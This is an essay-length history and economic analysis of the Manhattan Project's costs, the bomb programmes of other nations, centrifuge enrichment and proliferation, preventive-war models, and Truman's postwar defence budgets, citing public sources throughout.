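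With hindsight, the United States could have saved the $1 billion it spent on the three uranium separation plants, more than half the programme's total cost, and still had a bomb in August 1945. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. The first nuclear explosion, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, was a plutonium device, and the United States dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki only three days after its uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

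Nobody could have known this in 1942. The plutonium route nearly failed over implosion, and Ord suggests that the scientists might have abandoned plutonium altogether if they had foreseen the problem. If each route had an independent 60 per cent chance of delivering a bomb in time, pursuing both would raise the chance of success to 84 per cent. Spending an extra $1 billion for those 24 percentage points makes sense if a bomb in time is worth more than about $4.2 billion. The war was costing the United States about $200 million a day, so the second route was worth funding if a bomb could be expected to shorten the war by at least three weeks.

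The centrifuge is a better example of what can be lost through haste. Many scientists had thought it the most promising method. But according to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, the experimental machine separated only 60 per cent as much as theory predicted, so a small plant planned with 6,000 machines might need 25,000. The full-size model shook badly at certain speeds, and its motors and bearings kept failing. The committee passed over the centrifuge for production in November 1942 and allowed only limited research, which Groves ended in January 1944.

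The United States had led in centrifuge design until then (Kemp 2009, *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*). After the war, small teams made the centrifuge work with fairly minor changes that used existing engineering, and it proved about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams settled too early on one basic design and then only tinkered with it. A programme with five more years might have rethought the machine. Groves had to choose among methods he could start building that winter, so he chose two very expensive ones.

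Groves made a similar choice at the very end. After the July test, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested reworking the uranium from the gun-type bomb into several implosion bombs, each of which would need much less material. According to Wellerstein, Groves refused because he wanted the bomb ready as soon as possible.

### Why the others held back

Germany started first. In April 1939 officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office set up a secret project immediately afterwards. Kurt Diebner, a physicist at Army Ordnance, got the programme going, and the army drafted Werner Heisenberg, the country's leading theoretical physicist, that September, according to *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*. By 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that either route to a bomb was feasible in principle but would take many years.

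In June 1942, Germany decided against building a bomb. According to *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007), Hitler chose to give priority to short-term projects, which ruled out a bomb. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, offered support for a small reactor as a possible source of electricity. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939–1945* (2016) reports that Germany ended work on a bomb because it would be extremely expensive, take a long time and do nothing to win the war.

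*Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, reports that Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, and that the German arms industry was already short of raw materials and workers. It adds that Heisenberg could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. The time estimate was good, since the Americans, with far greater resources, needed almost three years from Groves's appointment in September 1942. Germany surrendered less than three years after its decision, so even a German project that matched the American one would probably have come too late.

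Some of the pessimism rested on mistakes. German scientists measured graphite wrongly and ruled it out for reactors, which left them dependent on heavy water, a rare substance that came mainly from one plant in occupied Norway. They arranged the uranium in layers until February 1945, when they first tried a lattice, which worked much better. Heisenberg also wrongly thought a bomb needed tons of uranium, according to *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)*. Historians have long argued over whether he wanted to fail. Wellerstein thinks the scientists' understanding mattered less than Germany's lack of anything close to an industrial programme.

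British scientists greatly underestimated what the bomb would cost, and their report helped persuade the Americans to begin. German errors made the bomb look harder to build than it was, which gave Germany one more reason to stop.

Britain had the best early theory and, for a while, the most advanced plans. *Churchill's Bomb*, a Physics Today review of a book by Graham Farmelo, notes that Britain's own programme, Tube Alloys, began months before the Manhattan Project. But Britain soon became the junior partner, and British scientists joined the work at Los Alamos. At the wartime exchange rate of four dollars to the pound, the MAUD plant would have cost £5 million, whereas the American programme cost about £460 million. Britain would have had to find such a sum during a war for which it already depended on American supplies. It also had less reason to try once its ally had begun, because an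 American bomb did not threaten it and would serve just as well against Germany.

The Soviet Union had an official programme from 1939 but gave it much lower priority when Germany invaded in June 1941. It revived the work in 1943 with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Soviet physicists had wrongly concluded that a reactor needed enriched uranium, an error they corrected only with the help of spies. The Soviet programme had a couple of tonnes of uranium, while the American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes.

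Japan assigned about 100 researchers to the bomb in 1941, but it was also short of uranium. That was enough people for useful physics but not to build a separation plant, and Japan had no industry to spare for one. The United States had a much larger economy, factories that no enemy could bomb, and an unusual supply of scientists. Ord cites an estimate that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists worked on the project, including refugees whom Hitler had driven out of Europe. Their work took only about 8 per cent of the budget, but no other country could have hired the same people, however much it offered.

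All five governments also had to decide without knowing whether the bomb would work. Even Fermi thought in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". Ord compares the governments' position to an auction in which every bidder pays and only those who bid enough get anything. A state that spent half of what a bomb required would have lost the money and had no weapon. A government that did not know whether a bomb would cost $20 million or $20 billion would naturally choose a small research programme.

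The MAUD report made the Americans think a bomb was more likely to work, but success was still uncertain. DuPont told Groves in the autumn of 1942 that nobody yet knew whether a chain reaction would work, and that the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low even if everything went well. In Hoppe's model, rivals facing odds like these should each wait for the other to find out whether the technology works. The United States went ahead because it believed that a bomb, whether its own or Germany's, might decide the war.

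### The fear of a German bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because of its military uses. After the discovery of fission he pressed colleagues to stop publishing, and in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Einstein signed. Szilard believed the Allies were racing Hitler. Hahn had discovered fission in Germany, and there seemed no reason the Germans would lose their lead.

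Fear of Germany was not enough to get the American programme much money. Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, head of the National Bureau of Standards, which received $6,000 at first. In June 1941, a research board approved $241,000 of the $583,000 Briggs had requested for the next six months. When the MAUD report arrived in Washington, Briggs filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence, an influential physicist at Berkeley, about the British results, and Lawrence campaigned for a larger effort.

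Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and indicated that he could find the money, but did not allow construction. In March 1942 Roosevelt wrote that time was "very much of the essence", and in December he approved a plan costing $500 million. The German threat had been part of the argument throughout, but Roosevelt committed large sums only after the scientists could offer a plausible weapon and a date for its completion.

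Germany had dropped out by then, having decided against a bomb in June 1942, three months before Groves took over. The Americans had spent only $15 million up to that point, so more than 99 per cent of their spending came after Germany had left the race.

The Allies made little effort to find out how far the German programme had advanced. Ord finds this puzzling, since they took the programme seriously enough to sabotage the Norwegian heavy-water plant repeatedly. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States had little reliable intelligence about the German programme until late in the war. The Americans learned that German work had never left the laboratory, and had foundered by the middle of 1942, only after a special mission followed the Allied armies into Europe.

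Better intelligence might not have stopped the project. A spy who found a small laboratory in Berlin could not have ruled out a factory somewhere else, and a wrong guess could have left Hitler with a monopoly on atomic bombs. But better intelligence could have changed how much the Americans were willing to spend on speed. In the basic preemption example, a state that knows it has no rival waits almost two years longer and spends about half as much. The Americans also wanted the bomb for a war they were already fighting, so they had a reason to hurry whatever the Germans did.

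*Are you really in a race?* goes further, arguing that scientists' advocacy, based on a false belief, may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. No other government made a serious attempt during the war, but a decade seems long. The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union after 1945 would have given both a reason to build the bomb, and both had physicists who knew it was probably possible.

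The fear of a German bomb had faded well before the American one was ready. A review on the history site Bunk argues that the scientists' original motive was weakening by the end of 1944, and Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test. By the end of 1944 the United States had already spent most of the money, just over half of it in that year. Stopping then would have saved only the rest, while finishing would produce a weapon to use against Japan. Some officials also hoped the bomb would give the United States more leverage over the Soviet Union after the war.

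Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, telling him that Congress would want to know what it had got for the $2 billion spent on the bomb. Money already spent is no reason to use a weapon, though a politician who had hidden the spending from Congress might well have felt that it was. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Harry Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had been told the terms of surrender and given a chance to accept them, but the petition never reached him. Einstein later said several times that he would not have lifted a finger if he had known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

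Later accounts have tended to attribute the whole project to the German threat. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* describes a distinct shift from research to production in late 1942. It notes that officials sometimes preferred to stress continuity because fear of the Nazis was easier to defend than what came later.

### Was the bomb cheap for what it promised?

One view is that only a war could have produced such a budget. *Are you really in a race?* says that spending 0.4 per cent of GDP on one uncertain weapon would have been harder to justify in peacetime. The war also let the project continue as its cost estimates rose. In a little over a year the expected cost went from at most $130 million to $500 million, and the final cost was more than three times the $500 million estimate. Normally each increase would have given opponents a new chance to stop the work. The Department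 of Energy notes that secrecy allowed officials to make decisions with little regard for ordinary peacetime politics, and that Groves knew the money would come as long as the White House supported him.

In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace (2015) argues that nobody had considered and rejected such an investment earlier, and that people thought the bomb worth a significant share of GDP as soon as they took the possibility seriously. This offers some support for the opposite view, that the bomb was simply a good buy, and it describes the United States fairly well. But Germany took the possibility seriously in 1942 and decided it was not worth the money.

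The first atomic bombs also cost more than conventional explosives for the same explosive power. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) puts conventional explosive at about $10,500 a ton in 2014 dollars, and an early atomic bomb at about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent once the factories existed. Spreading the whole cost of the project over the nine bombs the United States had built by the summer of 1946 raises the bomb's figure to $111,000 per ton. Even that may be too low, because it treats a total in 1996 dollars as if it were in 2014 dollars. AI Impacts also quotes a total of $26 billion, which gives about $144,000 per ton.

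The lower figure is also unreliable. It assumes that an extra bomb cost $25 million, a number the pilot of the Nagasaki mission gave an admiral before takeoff. Ord estimates running costs of about $97 million for each uranium bomb. With the same conversion and a yield of 13,000 tons, that is roughly $100,000 a ton, nearly ten times the price of TNT. The $25 million might be about right for a plutonium bomb, but it can't be right for the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

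The bomb looks less expensive when its cost is measured per person killed. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online essay, uses an estimate of about £5,000 per death for conventional firebombing, which it tentatively converts to $10,000. At about 100,000 deaths per atomic bomb, the wartime bombs cost roughly the same per death, even including the whole Manhattan Project. Ord's figures for deaths by the end of 1945 are 140,000 at Hiroshima and about 60 per cent as many at Nagasaki, which gives a cost of about $8,000 per death. If the firebombing estimate is in wartime pounds, the converted figure should be $20,000, and the atomic bombs were considerably cheaper. The essay estimates that by 1950, when the United States had more than 100 bombs, they were about ten times cheaper than firebombing.

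Several replies to the essay object that costs like these leave out what was new. One aircraft could now destroy a city in a single mission, while conventional bombers needed a long campaign. Grace makes the related point that bombers and their crews cost much more than the explosives they carried. Other replies question whether the early bombs were that powerful in practice, because the United States had very few and slow propeller bombers might not have got past determined defences. The American monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949, and for much of that time the arsenal was small.

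On these figures, the bomb was an expensive way to get explosive power in 1945. The American government funded it instead for a chance to end the war sooner and as insurance against a German bomb, and nine days of war spending was a low price for either. But all five countries were at war, and in four of them the fighting made it harder to spare resources for the bomb. The United States could put 125,000 people to work on a weapon that might arrive too late, while Germany and the Soviet Union needed their workers and materials for the next campaign.

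## What the bomb cost those who came later

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Britain, France and China had followed by the end of 1964. These countries knew that a bomb could work, which no government had known in 1942, and they could copy some of what the United States had paid to find out. But the United States had spent most of its money on factories, which the later countries also had to build.

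### How the Soviet Union caught up

The explosion at Hiroshima revealed the most important secret, that an atomic bomb could be built. Ord points out that this was only a single bit of information, but during the war governments had been unable to tell whether a bomb would take years or decades. Immediately after Hiroshima, Stalin expanded the small Soviet programme and made it the country's first priority. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes how the state put hundreds of research institutes, design bureaus and factories to work on it.

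Soviet spies had already supplied much of the science. In 1943 they reported that the Americans were interested in plutonium, which Soviet physicists had not thought of using in a bomb. Those physicists had overlooked a 1940 American article in a leading journal on neptunium, which decays into plutonium, and found it only after the spies' report. An online encyclopedia article, *Soviet atomic bomb project*, credits Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass, who both worked at Los Alamos, with detailed descriptions of the implosion bomb. *Rare photos of the Soviet bomb project* (2012) reproduces Soviet drawings of the bomb with labels in English followed by Russian translations. The scientists at Los Alamos had nearly failed to make implosion work, so the information about it was probably the most valuable technical help the spies gave.

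Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, its own account of the project. Groves had commissioned it because he expected the scientists to scatter after the war and talk. It set out what they were free to discuss, and anyone who went further risked prosecution. The report covered uranium separation, reactors and plutonium, but not implosion. Ord thinks the report would have greatly helped many other countries. The Soviet Union already knew most of what was in it and mainly used it to check what its spies had reported.

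One exception was a sentence in the first edition about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The Americans cut it from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence, and the cut alerted them to the problem.

All this saved the Soviet Union a great deal of research, but research had taken only about 8 per cent of the American budget. Any country that knew the plutonium route worked could save more by using it for a first bomb and not building uranium separation plants. The Americans had built three, at a cost of $1 billion. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, though the Soviet Union also built a gaseous diffusion plant in the Urals.

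Even with this help, the Soviet Union took longer than the United States. The Americans tested their first bomb less than three years after Groves's appointment, with no earlier design to copy. The Soviet Union took four years from Hiroshima, although it had the American design and gave the project the highest priority. The war had devastated the country, and its industry had been weaker to begin with. The need to build mines and factories, more than missing knowledge, probably determined how long the American monopoly lasted.

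The Soviet project was seriously short of uranium. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. Soviet troops found some uranium in Germany, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, thought it brought the first Soviet plutonium reactor forward by about a year. Low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control for long, but mining it takes a lot of labour. In 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviet project employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people, most of them in mining. The American project had employed about 125,000 at its peak, not counting the miners in the Belgian Congo and Canada who supplied much of its ore.

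Many of the Soviet workers had no choice. According to *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, the security police decided in February 1945 to send deported Crimean Tatars and skilled convicts to the uranium mines of Central Asia, and 2,295 prisoners were working there by August. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* cites CIA documents that reported about 60,000 convicts at Chelyabinsk-40, the centre that produced the plutonium. There is no reliable total in roubles, and such a total would be a poor measure of the resources the country used, because the project relied on forced labour and planners set the prices.

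Shamberg objects to accounts that treat the spies as the fathers of the Soviet bomb. Soviet physicists had built Europe's first cyclotron, a particle accelerator, and were using it by 1937. Several people who worked on it later led the bomb project. A country without such capable scientists could not have done much with the stolen documents. How much a follower saves therefore depends on the quality of its scientists as well as on how much information leaks.

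### Britain, France and China

Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but a 1946 American law ended the exchange of atomic information, so Britain had to build its own reactors and weapons laboratory. It tested a plutonium bomb in October 1952. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he discovered that the previous government had spent nearly £100 million on the project without telling Parliament. That is about $280 million at the exchange rate after the pound was devalued in 1949, or $400 million at the rate before. Adjusted for inflation, this is 10 to 15 per cent of the cost of the American wartime programme.

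In the worked model of two rivals, a discount of about 29 per cent for the follower was enough for each state to prefer that the other go first. Britain's saving was much larger. If governments in 1942 had expected such a discount, and had not been at war, they would have had good reason to wait for another state to go first.

France had played only a small part in the wartime work. In 1952 its parliament voted about 38 billion francs, roughly $110 million, for a five-year atomic energy plan. The plan was officially civil, but its reactors produced plutonium, and France tested a bomb in February 1960. Because civil and military spending were mixed, the cost of the French bomb alone is hard to estimate.

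China tested a uranium bomb in October 1964. In their 1988 history *China Builds the Bomb*, John Lewis and Xue Litai estimated that the programme had cost 10.7 billion yuan, or about $4.1 billion. The American wartime programme cost about $2.9 billion in 1957 dollars, so China, the fifth country to build a bomb, may have paid more than the first. The comparison is rough, because the official exchange rate was not a market price and the Chinese figure covers nearly ten years of work. A higher cost is plausible, though, because the Soviet advisers who helped at first left in 1960, and China had to create much of the necessary industry as it went along.

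| | First test | Years after the American test | Material | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 | Plutonium | No reliable total |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7.2 | Plutonium | Nearly £100 million |
| France | February 1960 | 14.6 | Plutonium | About 38 billion francs for the 1952 plan, partly civil |
| China | October 1964 | 19.3 | Uranium-235 | 10.7 billion yuan |

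The model used the same cost curve for both rivals. In practice each country has its own, because the cost depends on what its industry can already make. The bomb was still expensive for a country as poor as China was then, even after nineteen years of general progress and with a proven design.

### Why the United States did not attack first

A state that is ahead can also try to keep its lead by force. In a private note of June 1946, Truman proposed stockpiling atomic bombs and using one on Stalin. Senior officials seriously considered a preventive war, an attack to stop a rival from growing stronger, but the United States never launched one.

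Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, use a bargaining model to work out when a leader would strike. Two states are dividing something worth 1 a year. The leader would win a war with probability p while it alone has the new weapon, and with a lower probability q once both have it. The winner takes everything. War also costs the leader a and the rival b in every year from then on, measured on the same scale. The rival has a probability λ of getting the weapon in the coming year, and the interest rate is r. The leader attacks if

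λ[(p − q) − (a + b)]/r > 1 − p + a.

The right-hand side is what the leader gives up by fighting now. A rival that wants time can offer to concede the whole prize until it has the weapon, whereas war is worth only p − a to the leader. The left-hand side is what the leader gains by fighting: the permanent loss of bargaining power it avoids, minus the costs of the war, weighted by the chance that the loss is about to happen. The rival cannot avert war by promising to behave the same way after it gets the weapon, because it will then have good reason to demand more.

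Suppose p is 0.9, q is 0.5 and the interest rate is 5 per cent. If war costs each side 0.1 a year, the leader should attack once the rival has more than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in the coming year. If war costs each side 0.15 a year, the threshold rises to 12.5 per cent. If it costs each side 0.2 a year, the leader should never attack, even if the rival is certain to succeed in the coming year.

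A rival's chance of soon getting the bomb normally rises as its program advances. Bas and Coe show that this gives the leading state reason to delay a preventive war until the rival is close to success. Waiting is risky because the rival may finish early, and it gives the rival a strong incentive to hide its progress.

Leaders have attacked when war would do their own side little harm and the weapon was spreading quickly. In the early nineteenth century, Maori tribes in northern New Zealand got muskets from European traders and attacked tribes to the south that had none. Bas and Coe argue that these were preventive wars, because the northern tribes expected the others to get muskets soon. By some estimates, the fighting reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter.

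The United States had strong reasons to avoid war with the Soviet Union. It had nine atomic bombs in the summer of 1946 and 50 in the middle of 1948, too few for the number of Soviet targets. It had sent most of its army home, and Soviet forces could have retaliated by overrunning much of Western Europe. Nor could it strike only the Soviet bomb programme, because American intelligence did not know enough about where to aim. Some historians add that American leaders did not expect the public to support an unprovoked attack that might kill millions of civilians.

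The historian George Quester objected to the argument from cost because the United States was unprepared partly by choice. When it decided to rearm in 1950, it greatly strengthened its forces in about two years, and it could have done so in 1946. Bas and Coe suggest it saw no need to hurry. The intelligence services thought a Soviet test most likely by 1953, with a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. They had little information about the programme and did not know how much the spies had taken, and some analysts wrongly believed the West had cornered the supply of uranium. According to the foreword to Shamberg's paper, the American policy of containment was also based on the assumption that a usable Soviet bomb was about a decade away. A government that believed these estimates would have put λ close to zero in 1948.

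Bas and Coe accept that their model cannot show which explanation is right. American behaviour after 1949 gives some support to the argument from cost. By 1952 the United States had rearmed and the Soviet Union still had few bombs, yet the Americans did not attack. Better intelligence in the 1940s might have made the United States rearm sooner, but it probably would not have led to war.

The monopoly was therefore less useful than it looked. The United States could have exploited its four-year lead if it had spent that time building a large arsenal and the means to deliver it. For most of those years it did neither, so it never had a decisive military advantage.

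### How enriched uranium became cheap

For most countries after the first few, the hardest part of building a bomb was getting the material for it. In 1945 the best-known way to enrich uranium was gaseous diffusion, used at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), as quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, the plant had 44 acres under one roof, employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Kemp writes that a modern centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run off a single diesel generator, and that in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

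The centrifuge needs far fewer steps. Let α be the factor by which one stage of a plant raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp, writing in Physics Today (2008), put α at no more than 1.004 for gaseous diffusion and typically between 1.2 and 1.5 for a centrifuge. To go from natural uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235, a plant has to raise the ratio about 1,260 times, which takes at least

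n = ln(1,260)/ln(α)

stages. That is about 1,800 stages for diffusion and about 39 for a centrifuge with an α of 1.2. Diffusion plants also need large compressors to push the gas through the barriers, so they use about 10,000 watts for each square metre of floor. A centrifuge plant uses about 160, much the same as a restaurant.

The Americans had dropped the centrifuge during the war because their machines kept breaking down. Drawing on Kemp's research, Wellerstein (2012) explains in *Zippe's Centrifuges* that the Manhattan Project tried many methods but usually gave each one to a single laboratory. Jesse Beams's laboratory at the University of Virginia worked on the centrifuge but never found a reliable design. After the war, engineers held prisoner by the Soviet Union found one. Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe balanced the spinning tube on the point of a needle, used loose bearings so it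 could settle around its own centre of mass, and drove it with electromagnetic fields.

None of these techniques was new, so the saving from waiting came more from a better design, which somebody could have built in 1942, than from general progress in industry. If the Americans had set a second laboratory to work on the centrifuge, they might have found that design themselves, though perhaps not in time for the war.

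The centrifuge design spread largely through the people who knew it. The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956, and American officials brought him to Virginia, where he rebuilt the centrifuge between 1958 and 1960. The US government published his reports even though it considered its own centrifuge research secret. Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) lists new centrifuge programmes in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil over the next two decades. Almost all of them used Zippe's American reports.

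In 1960 the United States began to worry about what it had released about the centrifuge, so it paid the company Union Carbide to find out how easily another country could use the machine. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a team of no more than 15 people learned to make every component and within 15 months was running a cascade at 80 per cent efficiency. A cascade is a group of centrifuges connected so that each passes its enriched gas to the next.

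Union Carbide also estimated how long different kinds of country would need to produce highly enriched uranium or a first weapon this way. It revised the figures in 1964.

| Type of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, no American knowledge | 1964 estimate, with American knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
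| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Not possible alone | About 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

The last two columns show roughly how much time a follower saves. Union Carbide estimated that knowing about American work would save an industrial country three years and an intermediate one two. Its own team had been much quicker than any of these estimates, but the team had Zippe's design and American suppliers, and was not trying to build a full plant or a weapon.

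*Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, 1964), the revised Union Carbide study, estimated that a small centrifuge facility would cost about $43.5 million, plus $4.5 million a year to run. The facility would produce 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for at least one bomb. The study projected that better machines would cut these costs by as much as 75 per cent. In 2014 money the facility would have cost about $330 million, compared with Kemp's estimate of $20 million. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same equipment, but they suggest that the price halved about every 12 years.

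The price fell more slowly than in the worked model, where even the slowest case halved it every four years. A slow fall should give the leader a long time as the only state with the weapon. The Soviet Union, helped by its spies, shortened that time by paying a high price early. States that waited for enrichment to become cheap waited decades.

Stolen designs did not always save time. In 1975 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, stole centrifuge designs and details of suppliers for his country's weapons programme. Kemp argues that the theft probably slowed Pakistan down. The drawings showed an advanced machine that was hard to make, and they lacked important manufacturing details. Pakistan had to compromise so much on the design that its centrifuges worked less well than the simple machines other countries developed on their own. Khan later sold the same troublesome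 design to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Soviet Union had done better with stolen designs, partly because its sources were inside a project that had built a working bomb.

### Why so few states bought one

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could build them. Kemp counts 20 countries that acquired centrifuges, 14 of which reached a standard suitable for weapons without foreign help. Groups of 10 to 20 engineers have built prototypes in one or two years. He concludes that simple centrifuges are probably within reach of nearly any country, and that most hold back because they lack a motive.

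Fissile material is also only part of the cost. Oelrich and Barzashka, in *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, say that the simplest uranium bomb is easy to make once a country has the uranium. But a usable arsenal also needs aircraft or missiles, bases that can survive an attack, and a way to control the weapons. *Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings study by Stephen Schwartz and colleagues, estimates that the United States had spent about $5.8 trillion in 1996 dollars on nuclear weapons since 1940. About 7 per cent of this went on building the bombs and more than half on the systems to deliver them. A smaller country could spend far less, but a reliable deterrent would still cost far more than $20 million. One or two bombs with no safe way to deliver them might even provoke an attack.

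A country can also stop short of building a bomb but keep the ability to build one later, which many civil nuclear programmes provide. A plant large enough to fuel one commercial reactor could make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of bombs a year. Wood, Glaser and Kemp calculate that even if making the fuel at home cost three times the market price, the electricity would cost less than 10 per cent more. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that most countries capable of building a bomb seem satisfied with stopping there. Building one would put at risk their valuable trade and security ties with countries that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons.

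In the worked model, this means the yearly benefit of having the weapon is small or even negative for many states. A country under American protection gets much of the security a bomb would provide without paying for one. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges, but neither built a bomb. Pakistan had a much stronger reason to want one after India, its main rival, exploded a nuclear device in 1974. A lower price matters most to states like Pakistan that already want the weapon badly.

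Some governments may start a programme mainly to win concessions for stopping it. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) includes a model, written with Bas, in which a state can get a better deal once its programme has made progress. If some governments do this, the number of programmes overstates how many governments want to finish a bomb.

Export controls still help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp himself considers them useful against high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. NEI Magazine's *Tracking the technology* describes how the European company Urenco improved its machines from about one unit of enrichment work a year, or less, to nearly 100. A country that cannot buy or copy the better machines needs many more of the basic ones. Controls also further hinder governments that cannot organise a research programme well, such as Libya and possibly Iraq,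 according to Kemp.

Kemp's history may also make controls look weaker than they could be. The United States tried to restrict its most important information only after it was already public. According to the National Security Archive, the United States and its allies made only a half-hearted effort to stop Pakistan from building its plant because the Cold War mattered more to them. If controls could delay a programme by the two or three years that Union Carbide estimated, other governments would have more time to discover it and offer its owner a reason to stop. But Kemp has strong evidence that controls cannot stop a determined country with competent engineers.

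Treaties and alliances work mainly by changing what governments want, so their success supports Kemp's argument. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the international nuclear inspectorate, counted nine members that had done secret nuclear work or been suspected of it. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he wrote that all but Iraq and Syria gave up well before they had a weapon. His count must leave out North Korea, which joined in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Even so, very few members have built a weapon. Jenkins thinks most of them see the treaty as a way to avoid an arms race with their neighbours, which is close to the outcome of the preemption model in which both sides wait. Inspections help by making it more likely that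 each side would see the other move.

Jenkins adds that late starters cannot be sure of building a bomb without being attacked. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants. In terms of Bas and Coe's condition, these attacks did the attacker much less harm than a war with the Soviet Union would have, and the attackers knew where to aim. A reactor is large and gives off a lot of heat, but a small centrifuge plant can look like any other workshop, and inspectors cannot detect its faint emissions from more than a few kilometres away. Centrifuges made enriched uranium cheap, and they also made the threat of attack less reliable because their plants are harder to find.

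## The hydrogen bomb, rearmament and Apollo: what released American money

The United States could have afforded a much larger atomic arsenal during its four-year monopoly, and larger forces of every other kind. President Harry Truman chose not to buy them, and he kept to that decision through the Soviet blockade of Berlin and the first Soviet atomic test. Yet by 1953 the country was spending almost four times as much on defence as in 1950, and by 1966 it was putting more than 4 per cent of its federal budget into space, although prices had not fallen first in either case.

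### Truman's ceiling

In the summer of 1948 the armed services wanted almost $29 billion for the financial year beginning in July 1949, about twice what Truman had allowed. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The Formative Years*, a committee of senior officers spent seven weeks cutting this to $23.6 billion. James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, finally offered Truman three budgets and recommended the middle one.

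| Proposed budget | Army divisions | Combat ships | Air Force groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14.4 billion | 10 | 287 | 48 |
| $16.9 billion | 12 | 319 | 59 |
| $23 billion | 12 | 382 | 70 |

Truman chose the lowest defence figure, $14.4 billion. Consumer prices had risen by about a third since the end of the war, and he wanted a surplus to pay down the national debt. Even with defence at that level he expected a deficit of $873 million, so he asked Congress for new taxes. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, also worried that Europeans would take American deficits as a sign that the United States was heading for the kind of inflation that had ruined them. George Marshall, the secretary of state, doubted that the public would support a budget based on preparing for war.

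Truman set a ceiling on military spending before he had an assessment of the threat. In July 1948, soon after the Berlin blockade began, Forrestal asked for a study of the threats facing the country to guide the budget. Truman agreed but told him to plan forces that fit within the ceiling. The study, finished in November, concluded that the United States could accept some risk for the time being and that excessive armaments would damage the economy. According to its forecast, the Soviet Union would be capable of serious air attacks on the United States by 1955 at the latest.

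The atomic monopoly made the budget ceiling easier to accept. Forrestal warned that on $14.4 billion the United States could do little in a war except bomb the Soviet Union from England. But bombing looked cheap. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, reckoned that atomic weapons had taken only about a fortieth of military spending since 1945. David Lilienthal (1949), chairman of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which made the bombs, complained to Truman that Americans had come to see the stockpile as a cheap and easy answer to their military problems.

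Rivalry between the services also helped Truman. The Army and the Air Force attacked the Navy's plans for aircraft carriers, while the head of the Navy questioned whether American bombers could reach their targets. Forrestal told the service chiefs that the process had become "a competition for dollars". The services all wanted a higher total but could not agree on who should get the extra money, so they had no alternative to offer Congress.

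Truman did respond to some alarms. In the spring of 1948, after Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, he asked for about $3 billion more in military spending, but then insisted that spending level off. When Congress voted an extra $822 million for aircraft, he said he would not spend it immediately. On 1 July 1949, eight weeks before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, he set a lower military ceiling of $13 billion for the year beginning in July 1950.

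### The hydrogen bomb

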